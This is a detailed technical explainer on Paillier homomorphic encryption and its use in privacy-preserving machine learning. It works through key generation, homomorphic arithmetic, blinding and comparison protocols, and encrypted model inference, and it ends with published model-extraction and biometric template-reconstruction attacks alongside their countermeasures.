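# Paillier encryption in privacy-preserving machine learning

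## How Paillier encryption works and what the private key is for

Paillier encryption is a public-key encryption scheme that lets anyone add encrypted numbers without being able to read them. Users encrypt numbers with a public key, which they can share freely, and decrypt them with a private key, which they keep secret. Someone who has only the public key can combine encrypted numbers into an encryption of their sum, or multiply an encrypted number by a known one. Scoring a patient with a linear model and averaging the updates that several hospitals send to a shared model are both weighted sums, so researchers have built Paillier encryption into many systems for training and using models on private data. Pascal Paillier, then a cryptographer at the French smart-card company Gemplus, presented the scheme in *Public-Key Cryptosystems Based on Composite Degree Residuosity Classes* (1999) as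 one of three based on the same piece of number theory.

Paillier encryption addresses an older problem, which is how one party can compute on data it may not read. In *On Data Banks and Privacy Homomorphisms*, Rivest, Adleman and Dertouzos (1978) imagined a small loan company that keeps its records on a commercial time-sharing computer, where the operator's systems programmers could look at them. Encrypting the records would prevent this, but the computer could then do little more than store them. The company wants to know the size of the average loan, next month's expected income from payments, and how many loans exceed $5,000. It could buy its own computer, fetch all the records and decrypt them in the office, or persuade the operator to build a sealed processor that decrypts data only inside itself. The remaining option was an encryption function that would let the computer work on the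 records without decrypting them. Rivest and colleagues called such a function a privacy homomorphism and offered several examples, though Rivest said in the discussion printed with the paper that he did not consider any of them very satisfactory.

Paillier's scheme can answer the first two of the loan company's questions, which need only sums. It cannot answer the third on its own, because counting loans over $5,000 means comparing encrypted numbers, which requires someone to use the private key. In any system built on the scheme, privacy depends on who has this key (the key holder) and which encrypted numbers the key holder receives.

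### Keys, encryption and decryption

All the arithmetic is modular: "a mod n" means the remainder after dividing a by n, so 40 mod 35 is 5. To make a pair of keys, the future key holder picks two large random primes p and q of the same length and computes

n = pq,  λ = lcm(p−1, q−1),  g = n + 1,

where lcm is the least common multiple. The public key is n and g. The private key is the pair of primes, or equivalently λ, since anyone who knows the primes can compute λ and anyone who knows λ can work back to the primes. Paillier allowed many choices of the base g. Damgård and Jurik (2001), in *A Generalisation, a Simplification and Some Applications…*, pointed out that g = n + 1 is always as secure as any other, which leaves n as the only number that the key holder has to publish.

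Real moduli have more than 600 digits, but p = 5 and q = 7 are enough to show every step. They give n = 35, n² = 1,225, λ = lcm(4, 6) = 12 and g = 36. Decryption also uses the inverse of λ modulo n, the number that, when multiplied by λ, leaves remainder 1 on division by n. Here the inverse is 3, because 12 × 3 = 36, which is one more than 35. Some pairs of primes have no such inverse. With 3 and 7, n is 21 and λ is 6, and no multiple of 6 leaves remainder 1 on division by 21. Decryption then could not distinguish between messages 1, 8 and 15. *The Paillier Cryptosystem with Applications to Threshold ECDSA*, a guide from the security consultancy NCC Group, recommends primes with the same number of binary digits, which prevents this failure.

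To encrypt a message m, a whole number from 0 to n−1, the sender picks a fresh random number r below n that shares no factor with n and computes the ciphertext

c = g^m · r^n mod n².

The notation [m] stands for such a ciphertext. The first factor, g^m = (1+n)^m, simplifies to 1 + mn because all the other terms in its expansion contain n² and vanish modulo n². For m = 4 that is 1 + 4 × 35 = 141. With r = 2 the second factor is 2^35 mod 1,225 = 18, and 141 × 18 mod 1,225 = 88, so 88 is an encryption of 4. Encrypting 9 with r = 3 gives 316 × 607 mod 1,225 = 712.

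Only the random factor hides the message. Without it, 4 would always encrypt to 141, and anyone could subtract 1 and divide by 35. The factor gives each of the 35 possible messages 24 different ciphertexts, one for each permitted r, and no two messages share a ciphertext. Choosing r = 6 turns 4 into 741 instead of 88. Since 741 is larger than 712, the encryption of 9, this also illustrates the point in *Cloud-based Quadratic Optimization with Partially Homomorphic Encryption* (2018) that the order of the ciphertexts does not reveal the order of the messages. The sender must keep r as secret as m, since anyone who learns r can divide out r^n and read the message. Using the same r twice is also a mistake, because dividing one ciphertext by the other cancels the random factors and reveals the difference between the two messages.

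Decryption uses the function L(u) = (u − 1)/n:

m = L(c^λ mod n²) · λ⁻¹ mod n.

Raising c to the power λ gives g^(mλ) · r^(nλ), and the second factor equals 1 modulo n² whatever r was. This is because λ is defined so that r^λ leaves remainder 1 modulo n for every permitted r. So r^λ has the form 1 + tn for some whole number t. For r = 2, for example, 2^12 = 4,096 = 1 + 117 × 35. Raising 1 + tn to the power n gives 1 + tn² plus terms with higher powers of n, which is 1 modulo n². Only g^(mλ) remains, and by the expansion above it equals 1 + mλn modulo n². The function L subtracts 1 and divides by n, which leaves mλ mod n. Multiplying by the inverse of λ modulo n then gives m.

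To decrypt the ciphertext 88, the key holder computes 88^12 mod 1,225 = 456, then L(456) = 455/35 = 13, then 13 × 3 = 39, which is 4 modulo 35. For a modulus of realistic size, no known method can remove the random factor without λ.

### Adding and scaling without the private key

Multiplying two ciphertexts adds their messages, because the exponents of g add up:

[a] · [b] = g^(a+b) · (r_a · r_b)^n mod n² = [a + b].

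The product of the ciphertexts 88 and 712 is 181 modulo 1,225. Decrypting it gives 181^12 = 561 modulo 1,225, L(561) = 16, and 16 × 3 = 48, which is 13 modulo 35, the sum of 4 and 9. A key holder that receives only 181 learns the sum but nothing else about the two numbers. If it also sees 88 or 712, it can decrypt that number too, because the private key decrypts every ciphertext made with the matching public key. Many Paillier systems therefore have a second party add the data owners' encrypted values before sending the result to the key holder.

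Multiplying a ciphertext by g^k adds a known number k to the message, without a second ciphertext. For k = 5, 88 × 176 mod 1,225 = 788, which decrypts to 4 + 5 = 9. Raising a ciphertext to the power k multiplies the message by k, because it adds k copies of the message together. For k = 3, 88³ mod 1,225 = 372, which decrypts to 3 × 4 = 12. Together, these operations can compute any weighted sum with known weights. With weights 3 and 2, 88³ × 712² mod 1,225 = 543, which decrypts to 3 × 4 + 2 × 9 = 30.

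Such results can reveal the weights. Somebody who has seen both 88 and 372 can try 88², then 88³, and find that the multiplier was 3. The *API Documentation* for python-paillier, a widely used Python library, gives the same warning with a multiplier of 3.14, which an eavesdropper could recover by trying candidates. This matters if the multiplier is a weight in a company's confidential model. The remedy is rerandomisation, which multiplies the result by r^n for a fresh random r. Because r^n is an encryption of zero, the message doesn't change. With r = 3, 372 becomes 372 × 607 mod 1,225 = 404, which still decrypts to 12, but no power of 88 equals 404.

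Rerandomisation also protects the weights from the key holder, who can recover r as well as m from a ciphertext. In the weighted sum above, the random factors 2 and 3 combine into 2³ × 3² = 72. If the modulus is larger than 72, a key holder that chose those two factors could recover 72, split it into primes and read both weights from the exponents. A fresh random factor removes that information, but it doesn't hide what the key holder can work out from the decrypted message. For example, a key holder that sent an encrypted 4 and gets back an encrypted 12 knows the multiplier was 3.

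Rerandomising is slow, so python-paillier skips it for intermediate results and, by default, does it once, when a program retrieves the ciphertext to send it. NCC Group singles out 0 and 1 as the multipliers that most obviously need it. Raising a ciphertext to the power 0 always gives 1, and raising it to the power 1 leaves it unchanged, so both multipliers are easy to recognise.

All of this arithmetic is modulo n, so results that reach n wrap around. With n = 35, encrypting 20 twice and multiplying the ciphertexts gives a ciphertext that decrypts to 5, because 40 mod 35 is 5. The decrypted number alone doesn't reveal the error, so whoever designs a computation has to make sure in advance that every result stays below n. This is usually easy with a 600-digit modulus, although fractions use up the available range faster than one might expect.

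### Negative numbers and fractions

Machine learning needs negative numbers and fractions, but Paillier's messages are whole numbers from 0 to n − 1. To handle negative numbers, implementations usually represent −x as n − x and read any decrypted value above n/2 as negative. Addition still works because values wrap around at n. With n = 35, the number −4 becomes 31, and 9 + 31 = 40, which wraps around to 5, the correct result for 9 − 4. Results must now lie between −17 and 17, so 10 + 10 = 20 is read as −15.

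The python-paillier library reserves the middle third of the range to catch such errors. It treats values below n/3 as positive and values above 2n/3 as negative, and reports an overflow if a decrypted value falls between them. In the small example, 10 + 10 falls there and triggers the error. The check misses overflows that go past the middle third. For example, multiplying 9 by 3 gives 27, which is read as −8.

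Programs encode fractions in fixed point by multiplying each number by a fixed scale S and rounding to the nearest whole number. With S = 100, a model weight of 0.25 becomes 25 and a measurement of 3.5 becomes 350. Their product is 8,750, which must be divided by S² = 10,000 to give the correct answer, 0.875, because both factors were multiplied by S. *PADER* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a system for training recommendation models, tracks the scale by giving each value a level, which is the number of times S has been multiplied into it. The level of a product is the sum of the levels of its factors, and two values can be added only if they are at the same level. To add 0.5 to the product above, a program must encode it as 5,000 rather than 50. The sum is then 13,750, which decodes to 1.375. If the 0.5 is already encrypted as [50], anyone can raise it to the higher level by raising the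 ciphertext to the power 100.

Scaling back down is difficult. With ordinary numbers, a program would divide by S after each multiplication. With ciphertexts, division works only when the encrypted number is an exact multiple of the divisor. For example, with a modulus of 35, anyone can divide an encrypted 12 by 3 by raising the ciphertext to the power 12, the inverse of 3 modulo 35. The result is an encrypted 4. The same operation on an encrypted 13 gives an encrypted 16, which is not close to 13/3. Fixed-point products are rarely exact multiples of S, so the scale keeps growing until somebody decrypts. With a scale of 2^40 and a 2,048-bit modulus, about fifty factors of S fill the range, even if the underlying numbers stay close to 1. A single weighted sum uses two of these factors, so a training procedure that ran for hundreds of rounds on ciphertexts alone would run out of room.

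The python-paillier library uses a variable scale, a power of 16 whose exponent accompanies each ciphertext. The exponent is not encrypted. The library's *Security Caveats* acknowledges that the exponent reveals roughly how large the encrypted number is, and recommends agreeing on one exponent beforehand and converting every ciphertext to it before sending.

### What needs the key holder

The table separates what the public key is enough for from what takes the private key.

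| Operation | How it works | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt m | compute g^m · r^n mod n² | anyone |
| Add two encrypted numbers | multiply the ciphertexts | anyone |
| Add a known number k | multiply by g^k | anyone |
| Multiply by a known number k | raise to the power k | anyone |
| Rerandomise | multiply by r^n for a fresh r | anyone |
| Decrypt | raise to the power λ, apply L, multiply by λ⁻¹ | key holder |
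| Multiply two encrypted numbers | blinded exchange | anyone, with the key holder's help |
| Divide and round | blinded exchange | anyone, with the key holder's help |
| Compare two encrypted numbers | longer exchange | anyone, with the key holder's help |

In *Paillier Library*, the notes to a small C implementation, Bethencourt (2006) tells programmers to run any code that uses private keys or plaintexts only on trusted machines. They can handle ciphertexts and public keys wherever is convenient.

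Multiplying two encrypted numbers is the operation that machine learning misses most. Multiplying the ciphertexts only adds the messages, and raising one ciphertext to the power of another does nothing useful. The standard way round this is blinding: the party without the key adds a random number to each secret before the key holder decrypts it. *Secure Multilayer Perceptron Based On Homomorphic Encryption* (2018) uses it inside a neural network, as follows. A server holds [a] and [b] and wants [ab]. It picks two random numbers s and t below n, adds them under encryption, and sends [a + s] and [b + t] to the key holder. The key holder decrypts both, multiplies them, encrypts the product and sends it back. That product is

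(a + s)(b + t) = ab + at + bs + st.

The server knows s and t, so it can compute encryptions of at, bs and st by itself and subtract them, which leaves [ab].

Take a = 4, b = 6, s = 10 and t = 20, with n = 35 as before. The key holder sees 14 and 26 and returns an encryption of 14 × 26 = 364, which is 14 modulo 35. The server subtracts 4 × 20 + 6 × 10 + 10 × 20 = 340, which is 25 modulo 35. The result is 14 − 25 = −11, which is 24 modulo 35 and equals 4 × 6. The server does the subtraction on ciphertexts and never sees 4, 6 or 24.

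The key holder learns nothing about the true values from 14 and 26. Each random number is equally likely to be any value below n, so 14 is as likely to come from a = 4 as from any other a, and no amount of computing power changes that. The true values are less strongly protected from the server, because it holds encryptions of them and only the difficulty of breaking the encryption keeps it from reading them. The server needs a new random number for each value. If it blinds two values with the same number, the key holder can subtract one blinded value from the other and get the difference between the true values.

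Chen and colleagues do the same with one decryption. Their key holder decrypts [a + s], raises the other blinded ciphertext to the power a + s, and rerandomises the result before returning it. In their system the key holder is a shop and the party that computes on ciphertexts is a customer, so neither role has to belong to a large data centre.

Each such multiplication requires a round trip between the two parties, but they can sometimes avoid it. If one party knows the numbers a_i and b_i and the other knows x_i and y_i, they can evaluate (Σ a_i x_i) · (Σ b_i y_i) by multiplying encrypted numbers only by unencrypted ones. The key holder encrypts every product a_i b_j, and the other party multiplies each one by x_i y_j and adds up the results. With 100 terms in each sum, this takes 10,000 encryptions, and Chen and colleagues prove that no other way of splitting the formula between the parties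 needs fewer terms. Computing the two sums first and then multiplying them with blinding takes about 200 encryptions but requires one round trip.

Blinding also solves the problem of the growing scale. To divide an encrypted a by S, the server sends [a + s] to the key holder, who decrypts it, divides by S, rounds, and returns the encrypted quotient. The server then subtracts s/S. Rounding can make the answer off by one in the last place. The method fails outright if adding s carries the number past n or zero, but when s is drawn from the whole range, the probability of this is about |a|/n, which is negligible for any number of ordinary size.

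Comparison is harder, and Rivest and colleagues showed in 1978 that no choice of encryption function can make it easy. Suppose a server could encrypt numbers of its choice and tell which of two ciphertexts hides the larger number. It could then find any secret by binary search, halving the range of possible values with each comparison. This takes six comparisons when the modulus n is 35, and about 2,048 when n has 2,048 binary digits. Anyone can encrypt with a public key, so a public way to compare Paillier ciphertexts would let anyone decrypt them. A public test of equality would be just as damaging when there are few possible messages, since the server could encrypt each one and check for a match.

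So every comparison involves the key holder, and protocols differ in what each party learns about the outcome. *Lightweight and Secure Two-Party Range Queries over Outsourced Encrypted Databases* (Samanthula, Jiang and Bertino, 2014) presents a protocol that keeps the result encrypted, because the outcome itself can be sensitive. In their example, a cloud service stores five encrypted records and returns the second and fifth in answer to a query. Without decrypting anything, the service learns that those two records have something in common that the other three lack.

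### What the encryption guarantees

Paillier proved that the scheme is semantically secure. In Damgård and Jurik's form of the definition, an adversary who has the public key picks any message, receives an encryption of either that message or a random one, and has to guess which. The scheme is semantically secure if no adversary with a realistic amount of computing time does noticeably better than a coin toss. A ciphertext therefore gives no useful hint even to someone who has narrowed the message down to two candidates, which is often the situation with medical or financial data, where a label may be just "yes" or "no".

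The proof depends on the decisional composite residuosity assumption. Some numbers modulo n² are n-th powers, which means they equal y^n mod n² for some y. With n = 35, 24 of the 840 numbers that can occur as ciphertexts are 35th powers. The assumption is that, for large n, nobody who lacks the factors of n can efficiently tell a random n-th power from a random number that can occur as a ciphertext. The n-th powers are exactly the encryptions of zero, so one can test whether a ciphertext hides the message m by multiplying it by g^(−m) and checking whether the result is an n-th power. For the ciphertext 88 and the guess 4, the result is 18, which equals 2^35 mod 1225, so the guess is right. Breaking semantic security is therefore equivalent to breaking the assumption, since the ability to recognise n-th powers allows someone to test guesses about messages, and vice versa.

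Paillier also showed that no ciphertext is much easier to break than the others. An attacker can turn any ciphertext into a random one by adding a random number to the encrypted value and rerandomising, so a method that decrypted a sizeable fraction of ciphertexts could be used to decrypt any of them.

The assumption is stronger than assuming that factoring is hard. Anyone who can factor n can compute λ and decrypt everything, but it is not known whether breaking the scheme requires factoring n. Somebody might find a way to recognise n-th powers without doing so. In *Composite-Residuosity Based Cryptography* (2002), Paillier conceded that "very few things are known about these problems" and called for a careful study of them.

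Several encryption schemes before Paillier's hid messages in the difference between powers and non-powers. In the early 1980s, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali used squares and non-squares to encrypt one bit at a time. Josh Benaloh used higher powers in an electronic voting scheme, where each ciphertext carries a small number and multiplying ciphertexts adds up the votes. In 1998, Tatsuaki Okamoto and Shigenori Uchiyama encrypted much larger messages with a modulus of the form p²q. Paillier's contribution was to use nth powers modulo n², where the rule (1+n)^x = 1 + xn lets the key holder recover a large message directly.

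That direct decryption is the scheme's main practical advantage over another additive method, exponential ElGamal encryption. With exponential ElGamal, the key holder recovers only g^R, where R is the sum, and has to search for R itself. Damgård and Jurik estimate that the number of steps in this search is about the square root of the largest possible sum. A count of a million votes takes around a thousand steps, but a twenty-digit sum of fixed-point numbers takes around ten billion. ISO (2019) specifies both methods in its standard on homomorphic encryption, which it confirmed in 2024.

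Damgård and Jurik generalised Paillier's scheme by working modulo n^(s+1) for any whole number s, with messages up to n^s. Paillier's version is the case s = 1, in which a ciphertext is twice as long as the longest message it can carry. This ratio drops to 1.5 at s = 2 and approaches 1 as s grows. They proved that every version is secure under the same assumption as the original.

### Tampering, false data and collusion

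Semantic security protects against people who only read ciphertexts, but not against people who change them, and anyone can change a Paillier ciphertext. If a clinic sends the ciphertext 88 to report four cases, somebody on the network can cube it and pass on 372, which the key holder will decrypt to a valid 12. Cryptographers call an encryption scheme malleable when outsiders can turn one valid ciphertext into another in this way. Malleability is a defect in most uses of encryption, but Paillier can't avoid it because the operation that lets a server add two numbers also lets an intruder alter them. A digital signature on each message would stop an outsider on the network, but not a party that is supposed to do the computing.

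Malleability also limits what a key holder can safely decrypt. Suppose it refuses to decrypt the ciphertext 88 for a server but will decrypt others. The server can add 5 under encryption, rerandomise the result and submit it. It receives 9 and subtracts 5 to recover the original plaintext, 4. NCC Group notes that every homomorphic scheme has this weakness. A key holder that decrypts whatever it receives has therefore in effect given away its private key, so a sound protocol must fix in advance what the key holder will decrypt and in what form.

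Encryption also does not show that the number a participant sends is true, or even sensible. A participant that should send 0 or 1 can encrypt 50, and one that should send a gradient, the list of corrections that training makes to a model, can send that list multiplied by a thousand. The receiving server cannot tell the difference. Zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a checker that a statement is true and reveal nothing else, solve part of this problem. Damgård and Jurik constructed one showing that a ciphertext hides one of a list of permitted values, which is what an election needs. *Multiparty Computation from Threshold Homomorphic Encryption* (Cramer, Damgård and Nielsen, 2000) uses such proofs throughout a computation in which each participant holds a share of the private key. Each participant proves that it knows the numbers it encrypted and that it carried out each multiplication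 correctly, so the result is correct as long as cheaters are a minority. These proofs add processing time, and they cover only the form of the data and the steps of the computation, so a hospital can still encrypt a false diagnosis in the proper format and pass every check.

Many practical protocols leave the proofs out and assume that nobody cheats. Samanthula and colleagues describe the usual assumptions about how parties behave. An honest-but-curious party, which they call semi-honest, follows every step of the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. A malicious party may deviate from the protocol in any way. A covert party may cheat, but the others will probably catch it. The blinded multiplication described above is safe against an honest-but-curious key holder, but a malicious one could return an encryption of any number in place of the product, and the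 server would continue the computation with it.

The honest-but-curious assumption usually comes with a second one, that the parties do not collude. If the server gives its ciphertexts to the key holder, or the key holder gives its key to the server, the two can read everything. Samanthula and colleagues think collusion is unlikely between well-known cloud companies such as Google and Amazon, because it would put their reputations and revenues at risk. That is a reasonable guess about how such companies behave, but it does not cover an intruder who breaks into both or a court that orders them to hand over the ciphertexts and the key.

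## Scoring an encrypted input with a linear model

A linear model multiplies each input feature by a weight, then sums the products and a constant called the bias. Suppose a patient's phone holds measurements and a clinic's server holds the weights of a model that estimates risk. The patient wants to keep the measurements from the clinic, which does not want to share its model. Paillier encryption suits this case because the server knows the weights, so each multiplication involves only one encrypted number.

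The phone (the client) makes the key pair and keeps the private key. It encrypts each feature and sends [x₁], …, [x_d] to the server with the public key. The server computes

[w·x + b] = [x₁]^(w₁) · [x₂]^(w₂) · … · [x_d]^(w_d) · [b] mod n²,

where w·x, the dot product, is short for w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d. It rerandomises the result and returns it, and the client decrypts it. If the server encrypts b afresh for every request, the random factor in [b] already does the rerandomising.

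If x = (1.5, −0.4), w = (0.8, 2.5) and b = 0.1, then with a fixed-point scale of 100, the features become 150 and −40 and the weights become 80 and 250. The products have a scale of 10,000, so the server encodes the bias as 1,000. The client decrypts 150 × 80 − 40 × 250 + 1,000 = 3,000 and divides by 10,000 to get a score of 0.3.

### From the score to the prediction

In linear regression, the score is the prediction, so the client has its answer. Joye and Petitcolas (2019) showed in *PINFER* that one request and one response are also enough for logistic regression and support vector machines.

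Logistic regression turns the score t into a probability with the sigmoid function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which the server cannot compute on Paillier ciphertexts. Joye and Petitcolas leave this step to the client, which decrypts the score, 0.3, and computes σ(0.3) = 0.574. Returning the score reveals no more than returning the probability y would, because the client could recover the score from y as ln(y/(1 − y)). The same is true of any one-to-one function, such as tanh. Bos, Lauter and Naehrig had earlier kept the sigmoid on the server by using fully homomorphic encryption, which can also multiply ciphertexts. They approximated the sigmoid with a polynomial of degree seven, which gave about two correct digits, whereas the client's calculation is exact.

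Joye and Petitcolas estimate that with 30 features and a 2,048-bit modulus, the request takes about 15 kilobytes and the reply less than one.

They also describe the reverse arrangement, in which the server holds the private key and publishes its weights in encrypted form. The client downloads [w₁], …, [w_d] and [b] once. For each prediction, it raises each encrypted weight to the power of the corresponding feature, multiplies the results together with [b], and blinds the encrypted score with a random mask. The server decrypts the masked score and sends it back, and the client subtracts the mask. The download is about 16 kilobytes, and each prediction then sends less than a kilobyte in each direction.

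When the client holds the key, only the encryption hides the features, so someone who records a request and breaks the key years later can read them. When the server holds the key, the mask protects the features even if somebody breaks the encryption, but every client has an encrypted copy of the model that it could try to decrypt. Joye and Petitcolas suggest encrypting the model under a different key for each client, or changing keys regularly.

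### Returning only a label

A support vector machine sorts inputs into two classes by the sign of the score. Scores of 0.3 and 30 get the same label, so a client that receives the score learns more about the model than it would from the label. To withhold the score, the two parties have to compare it with zero while it is still encrypted. In *Machine Learning Classification over Encrypted Data*, Bost, Popa and colleagues (2015) adapted a protocol for this comparison and built several classifiers on it. In their linear classifier, the server holds the private key and the client computes the encrypted score from encrypted weights.

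Suppose the encrypted score is −3. In outline, the comparison runs as follows:

1. The client picks a random mask, say 37, adds it to the encrypted score and sends the server [34].
2. The server decrypts 34.
3. The score is negative exactly when the masked score is smaller than the mask. The two parties therefore compare 34, which only the server knows, with 37, which only the client knows.
4. The client learns whether 34 is smaller than 37, and the server does not.

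The client can't draw the mask from the whole range below n, because the masked score could then wrap around at n and the comparison in step 3 would give wrong answers. Bost and colleagues use masks about 100 bits longer than the scores, so the chance that a masked score reveals anything is negligible.

Step 3 uses a garbled circuit. One party writes the comparison as a circuit of logic gates and scrambles each gate's table, and the other evaluates the circuit on scrambled inputs without learning the bits behind them. The output is the answer combined with a random bit chosen by the first party. The first party also supplies an encryption of this bit, so the second can compute an encryption of the answer, which can then go to whichever party should decrypt it. The same comparison can therefore be used in larger protocols.

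Joye and Petitcolas replace the garbled circuit with a test on encrypted bits that needs only one request and one response. Along with [34], the client sends each bit of its mask, encrypted under the client's own key. For each position, the server subtracts the client's bit from its own, adds 1, and adds the number of higher positions where the two numbers differ. It can do this under encryption because it knows its own bits.

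In binary, 34 is 100010 and 37 is 100101. From left to right, the results are 1, 1, 1, 0, 3 and 2. A zero appears only where the two numbers first differ and the mask has the larger digit, so the zero means that 34 is smaller than 37. The server multiplies each result by a random nonzero number, shuffles them and sends them back. The client decrypts them and learns only whether one of them is zero.

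Because the score has a known maximum size, the parties need to test only the low-order digits and can correct the result with one more digit from each number. Even so, in the example with 30 features, the test covers 111 digits and the parties send about 56 kilobytes in each direction.

Joye and Petitcolas also offer a more efficient method, in which the client holds the only key. The server multiplies the encrypted score by a large secret number and adds a smaller one, so −3 might become −3 × 1,000 + 400 = −2,600. The client decrypts the result and reads its sign. The request takes 15 kilobytes and the reply less than one. Joye and Petitcolas advise using the method with care, as it has no security proof. The size of the decrypted number still depends on the size of the score, so a client may be able to tell very large scores from very small ones.

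### More than two classes

A linear model with several classes has one set of weights per class and picks the class with the highest score. A client that saw every comparison result would learn how the classes rank, not just the predicted label. Bost and colleagues therefore have the client shuffle the encrypted scores and let the server see the results. The server may learn that the third shuffled score is higher than the first, but it doesn't know which classes they belong to.

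The client needs the encrypted winner of each comparison for the next one, but does not know which score won. It sends the server both scores with random masks added. The server picks the larger score's ciphertext, rerandomises it and returns it with an encrypted bit that records the choice. The client uses this bit to remove the right mask under encryption. After the last comparison, the server tells the client the winning position, and the client undoes the shuffle to find the class.

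The same procedure handles the naive Bayes classifier. For each class, naive Bayes multiplies the share of cases in that class by the probability of each observed feature within the class. It then picks the class with the largest product. Paillier encryption cannot multiply encrypted probabilities, but adding their logarithms gives the logarithm of the product, and the class with the largest product also has the largest logarithm.

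For example, suppose that 10% of a clinic's patients have flu and 90% have a cold. Fever occurs in 80% of flu cases and 10% of colds, and cough occurs in 70% of flu cases and 60% of colds. For a patient with both symptoms, flu has the higher product, at 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.056 against 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.054 for a cold. Flu also has the higher sum if the server adds the natural logarithms of these probabilities, each multiplied by 1,000 and rounded. The sums are −2,303 − 223 − 357 = −2,883 for flu and −105 − 2,303 − 511 = −2,919 for a cold.

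The server encrypts a table of these logarithms, with an entry for every possible value of every feature in every class, and sends it to the client. The client picks the entries that match its features and adds them under encryption. The server doesn't see which entries the client picked. The tables in the experiments had fewer than 3,600 entries, and the server has to prepare them only once.

Bost and colleagues timed the classifiers on two desktop computers, with an artificial delay that made each network round trip take 40 milliseconds.

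| Data set | Classifier | Classes | Features | Total time | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | linear | 2 | 30 | 0.20 s | 36 kB |
| Credit approval | linear | 2 | 47 | 0.22 s | 40 kB |
| Breast cancer | naive Bayes | 2 | 9 | 0.48 s | 72 kB |
| Nursery applications | naive Bayes | 5 | 9 | 1.4 s | 151 kB |
| Audiology | naive Bayes | 24 | 70 | 3.8 s | 1,911 kB |

In the first row, the dot product took about 10 milliseconds and the comparison that hides the score took 194, almost twenty times as long. Much of that time was spent waiting for the network. General-purpose tools for secure computation were about 500 times slower, even on a simplified version of the nursery problem. The keys had only 1,024 bits, half the length in Joye and Petitcolas's estimates, so the arithmetic would take longer at current key sizes.

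### Matching faces

Face recognition systems also rely on dot products. A neural network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, called a template or embedding, so that two pictures of the same person give similar lists. If the system scales every template to length 1, the dot product of two templates is their cosine similarity, which is close to 1 for a good match.

In *Encrypted Vector Similarity Computations Using Partially Homomorphic Encryption*, Serengil and Ozpinar (2025) computed this similarity with their Python library LightPHE. An organisation creates the keys on its own premises and encrypts the templates of its registered users. When somebody tries to log in, a phone or a cloud server computes the new template and combines it with the stored encrypted one. The organisation decrypts the result and checks whether it exceeds a threshold.

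The matching device therefore sees the new face but not the stored template or the score. The key holder sees the exact score and knows the stored templates, so it could work out a new face's 128-number template from that face's scores against 128 sufficiently different stored faces.

With a 2,048-bit modulus, which gives 112-bit security, encrypting a template of 128 numbers took about 2.5 seconds, matching it took 0.4 seconds, and decrypting the score took 0.2 seconds. That is fast enough to check one claimed identity, but matching it against a million faces one after another would take almost five days.

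In the paper's measurements, Paillier was slower than fully homomorphic encryption, although the abstract describes partially homomorphic schemes such as Paillier as faster. With TenSEAL, a library for lattice-based encryption, matching the same template took 0.03 seconds and encrypting it took less than a hundredth of a second. Paillier's clear advantage was its public key, which was about a kilobyte, against 45 megabytes for TenSEAL. Its encrypted templates were smaller than TenSEAL's at 128 numbers (0.26 against 0.43 megabytes) but much larger at 4,096 numbers (8.2 against 0.43 megabytes).

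### What the client can learn about the model

When the client holds the key, the server sees only ciphertexts it cannot decrypt. It learns how many features the client sent and when, but nothing about their values. The model has weaker protection, because each exact score gives the client one equation in the weights and the bias. A model with d features has d + 1 unknowns, so the client can solve for all of them with d + 1 well-chosen queries.

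With the two-feature model above, a client needs three queries:

- x = (0, 0) returns 0.1, which is the bias.
- x = (1, 0) returns 0.9, so the first weight is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.
- x = (0, 1) returns 2.6, so the second weight is 2.6 − 0.1 = 2.5.

The client now has a copy of the model. This attack doesn't depend on encryption and works just as well against an ordinary prediction service. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) demonstrated it on logistic regression models that output probabilities. The attack needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies' probabilities differed from the originals' by less than one part in a billion. At Google's prices at the time, stealing a model would have cost less than ten cents. Joye and Petitcolas regard this leak as unavoidable and exclude it from their protocols' security guarantees.

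Encryption can make the theft easier, because the server cannot check whether the features are sensible. In the example, a dishonest client could encrypt 10,000 and 100,000,000 in place of 150 and −40. The server would then compute 80 × 10,000 + 250 × 100,000,000 + 1,000 = 25,000,801,000. The client could split this number into blocks of four digits from the right to get 250, 0080 and 1000, which are the two weights and the bias. A 2,048-bit modulus has room for all 31 parameters of the 30-feature model at Joye and Petitcolas's 53-bit precision, so a single query would be enough. The server can prevent this by requiring a zero-knowledge proof that every feature lies in its permitted range.

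Joye and Petitcolas suggest adding noise to the score, which the server can do under encryption. Noise blurs the result of one query, but a client can repeat the query and average the answers, and a hundred repetitions reduce the error tenfold. A service that sees queries in plaintext could counter this by always giving the same noisy answer to the same query, but a server that sees only ciphertexts cannot tell when a query is repeated. Noise also does little against oversized features, because it changes only the lowest digits of the result.

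A query limit helps only if it is lower than the number of unknowns, which means at most 30 queries for a model with 30 features and an intercept. A hospital that scores hundreds of patients could not work within such a limit, and clients who each stay within it can pool their answers. A client can also get around the limit by submitting oversized feature values, unless the server requires range proofs.

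Returning only the label makes the attack slower. In the example, a client can set the second feature to zero and vary the first until the label changes, at −0.125. Varying the second feature with the first at zero gives −0.04, so the weights are 8 and 25 times the bias. The client can't reproduce the scores without knowing the bias, but it can predict the label for every input from these ratios and the labels it has seen. With twenty halving steps for each feature, this takes about forty queries instead of three. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) reports that attacks without access to probabilities need up to 100 times as many queries as equation-solving attacks.

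If the client holds the encrypted weights, as in Bost and colleagues' linear classifier, it can learn even their scale by deviating from the protocol. In place of the score, it submits a single encrypted weight minus a number of its choice. The label then shows whether the weight is above or below that number, so the client can find the weight's exact value by binary search. The server cannot detect this, because the number it decrypts looks random either way. Bost and colleagues prove their protocols secure only against honest-but-curious parties.

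Similar attacks threaten the stored templates in biometric systems, where the template takes the place of the weights. In simulations for *TopoCryptoEEG* (2026), a system that identifies people by their brain waves, 33 exact scores were enough to recover a template of 32 numbers almost perfectly. In Serengil and Ozpinar's arrangement, whoever controls the phone could recover a stored face template the same way if the organisation sent the scores back to the phone.

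Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2026), in *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results*, showed that an attacker can recover face templates even when the system answers only yes or no. The attacker tries different faces until the system wrongly accepts one. Starting from that face, the attacker moves in random directions and uses binary search to find where acceptance turns into rejection. These boundary points all lie at the same distance from the stored template, so d + 1 of them determine a template with d dimensions. Face images the researchers generated from the recovered templates passed authentication more than 98% of the time.

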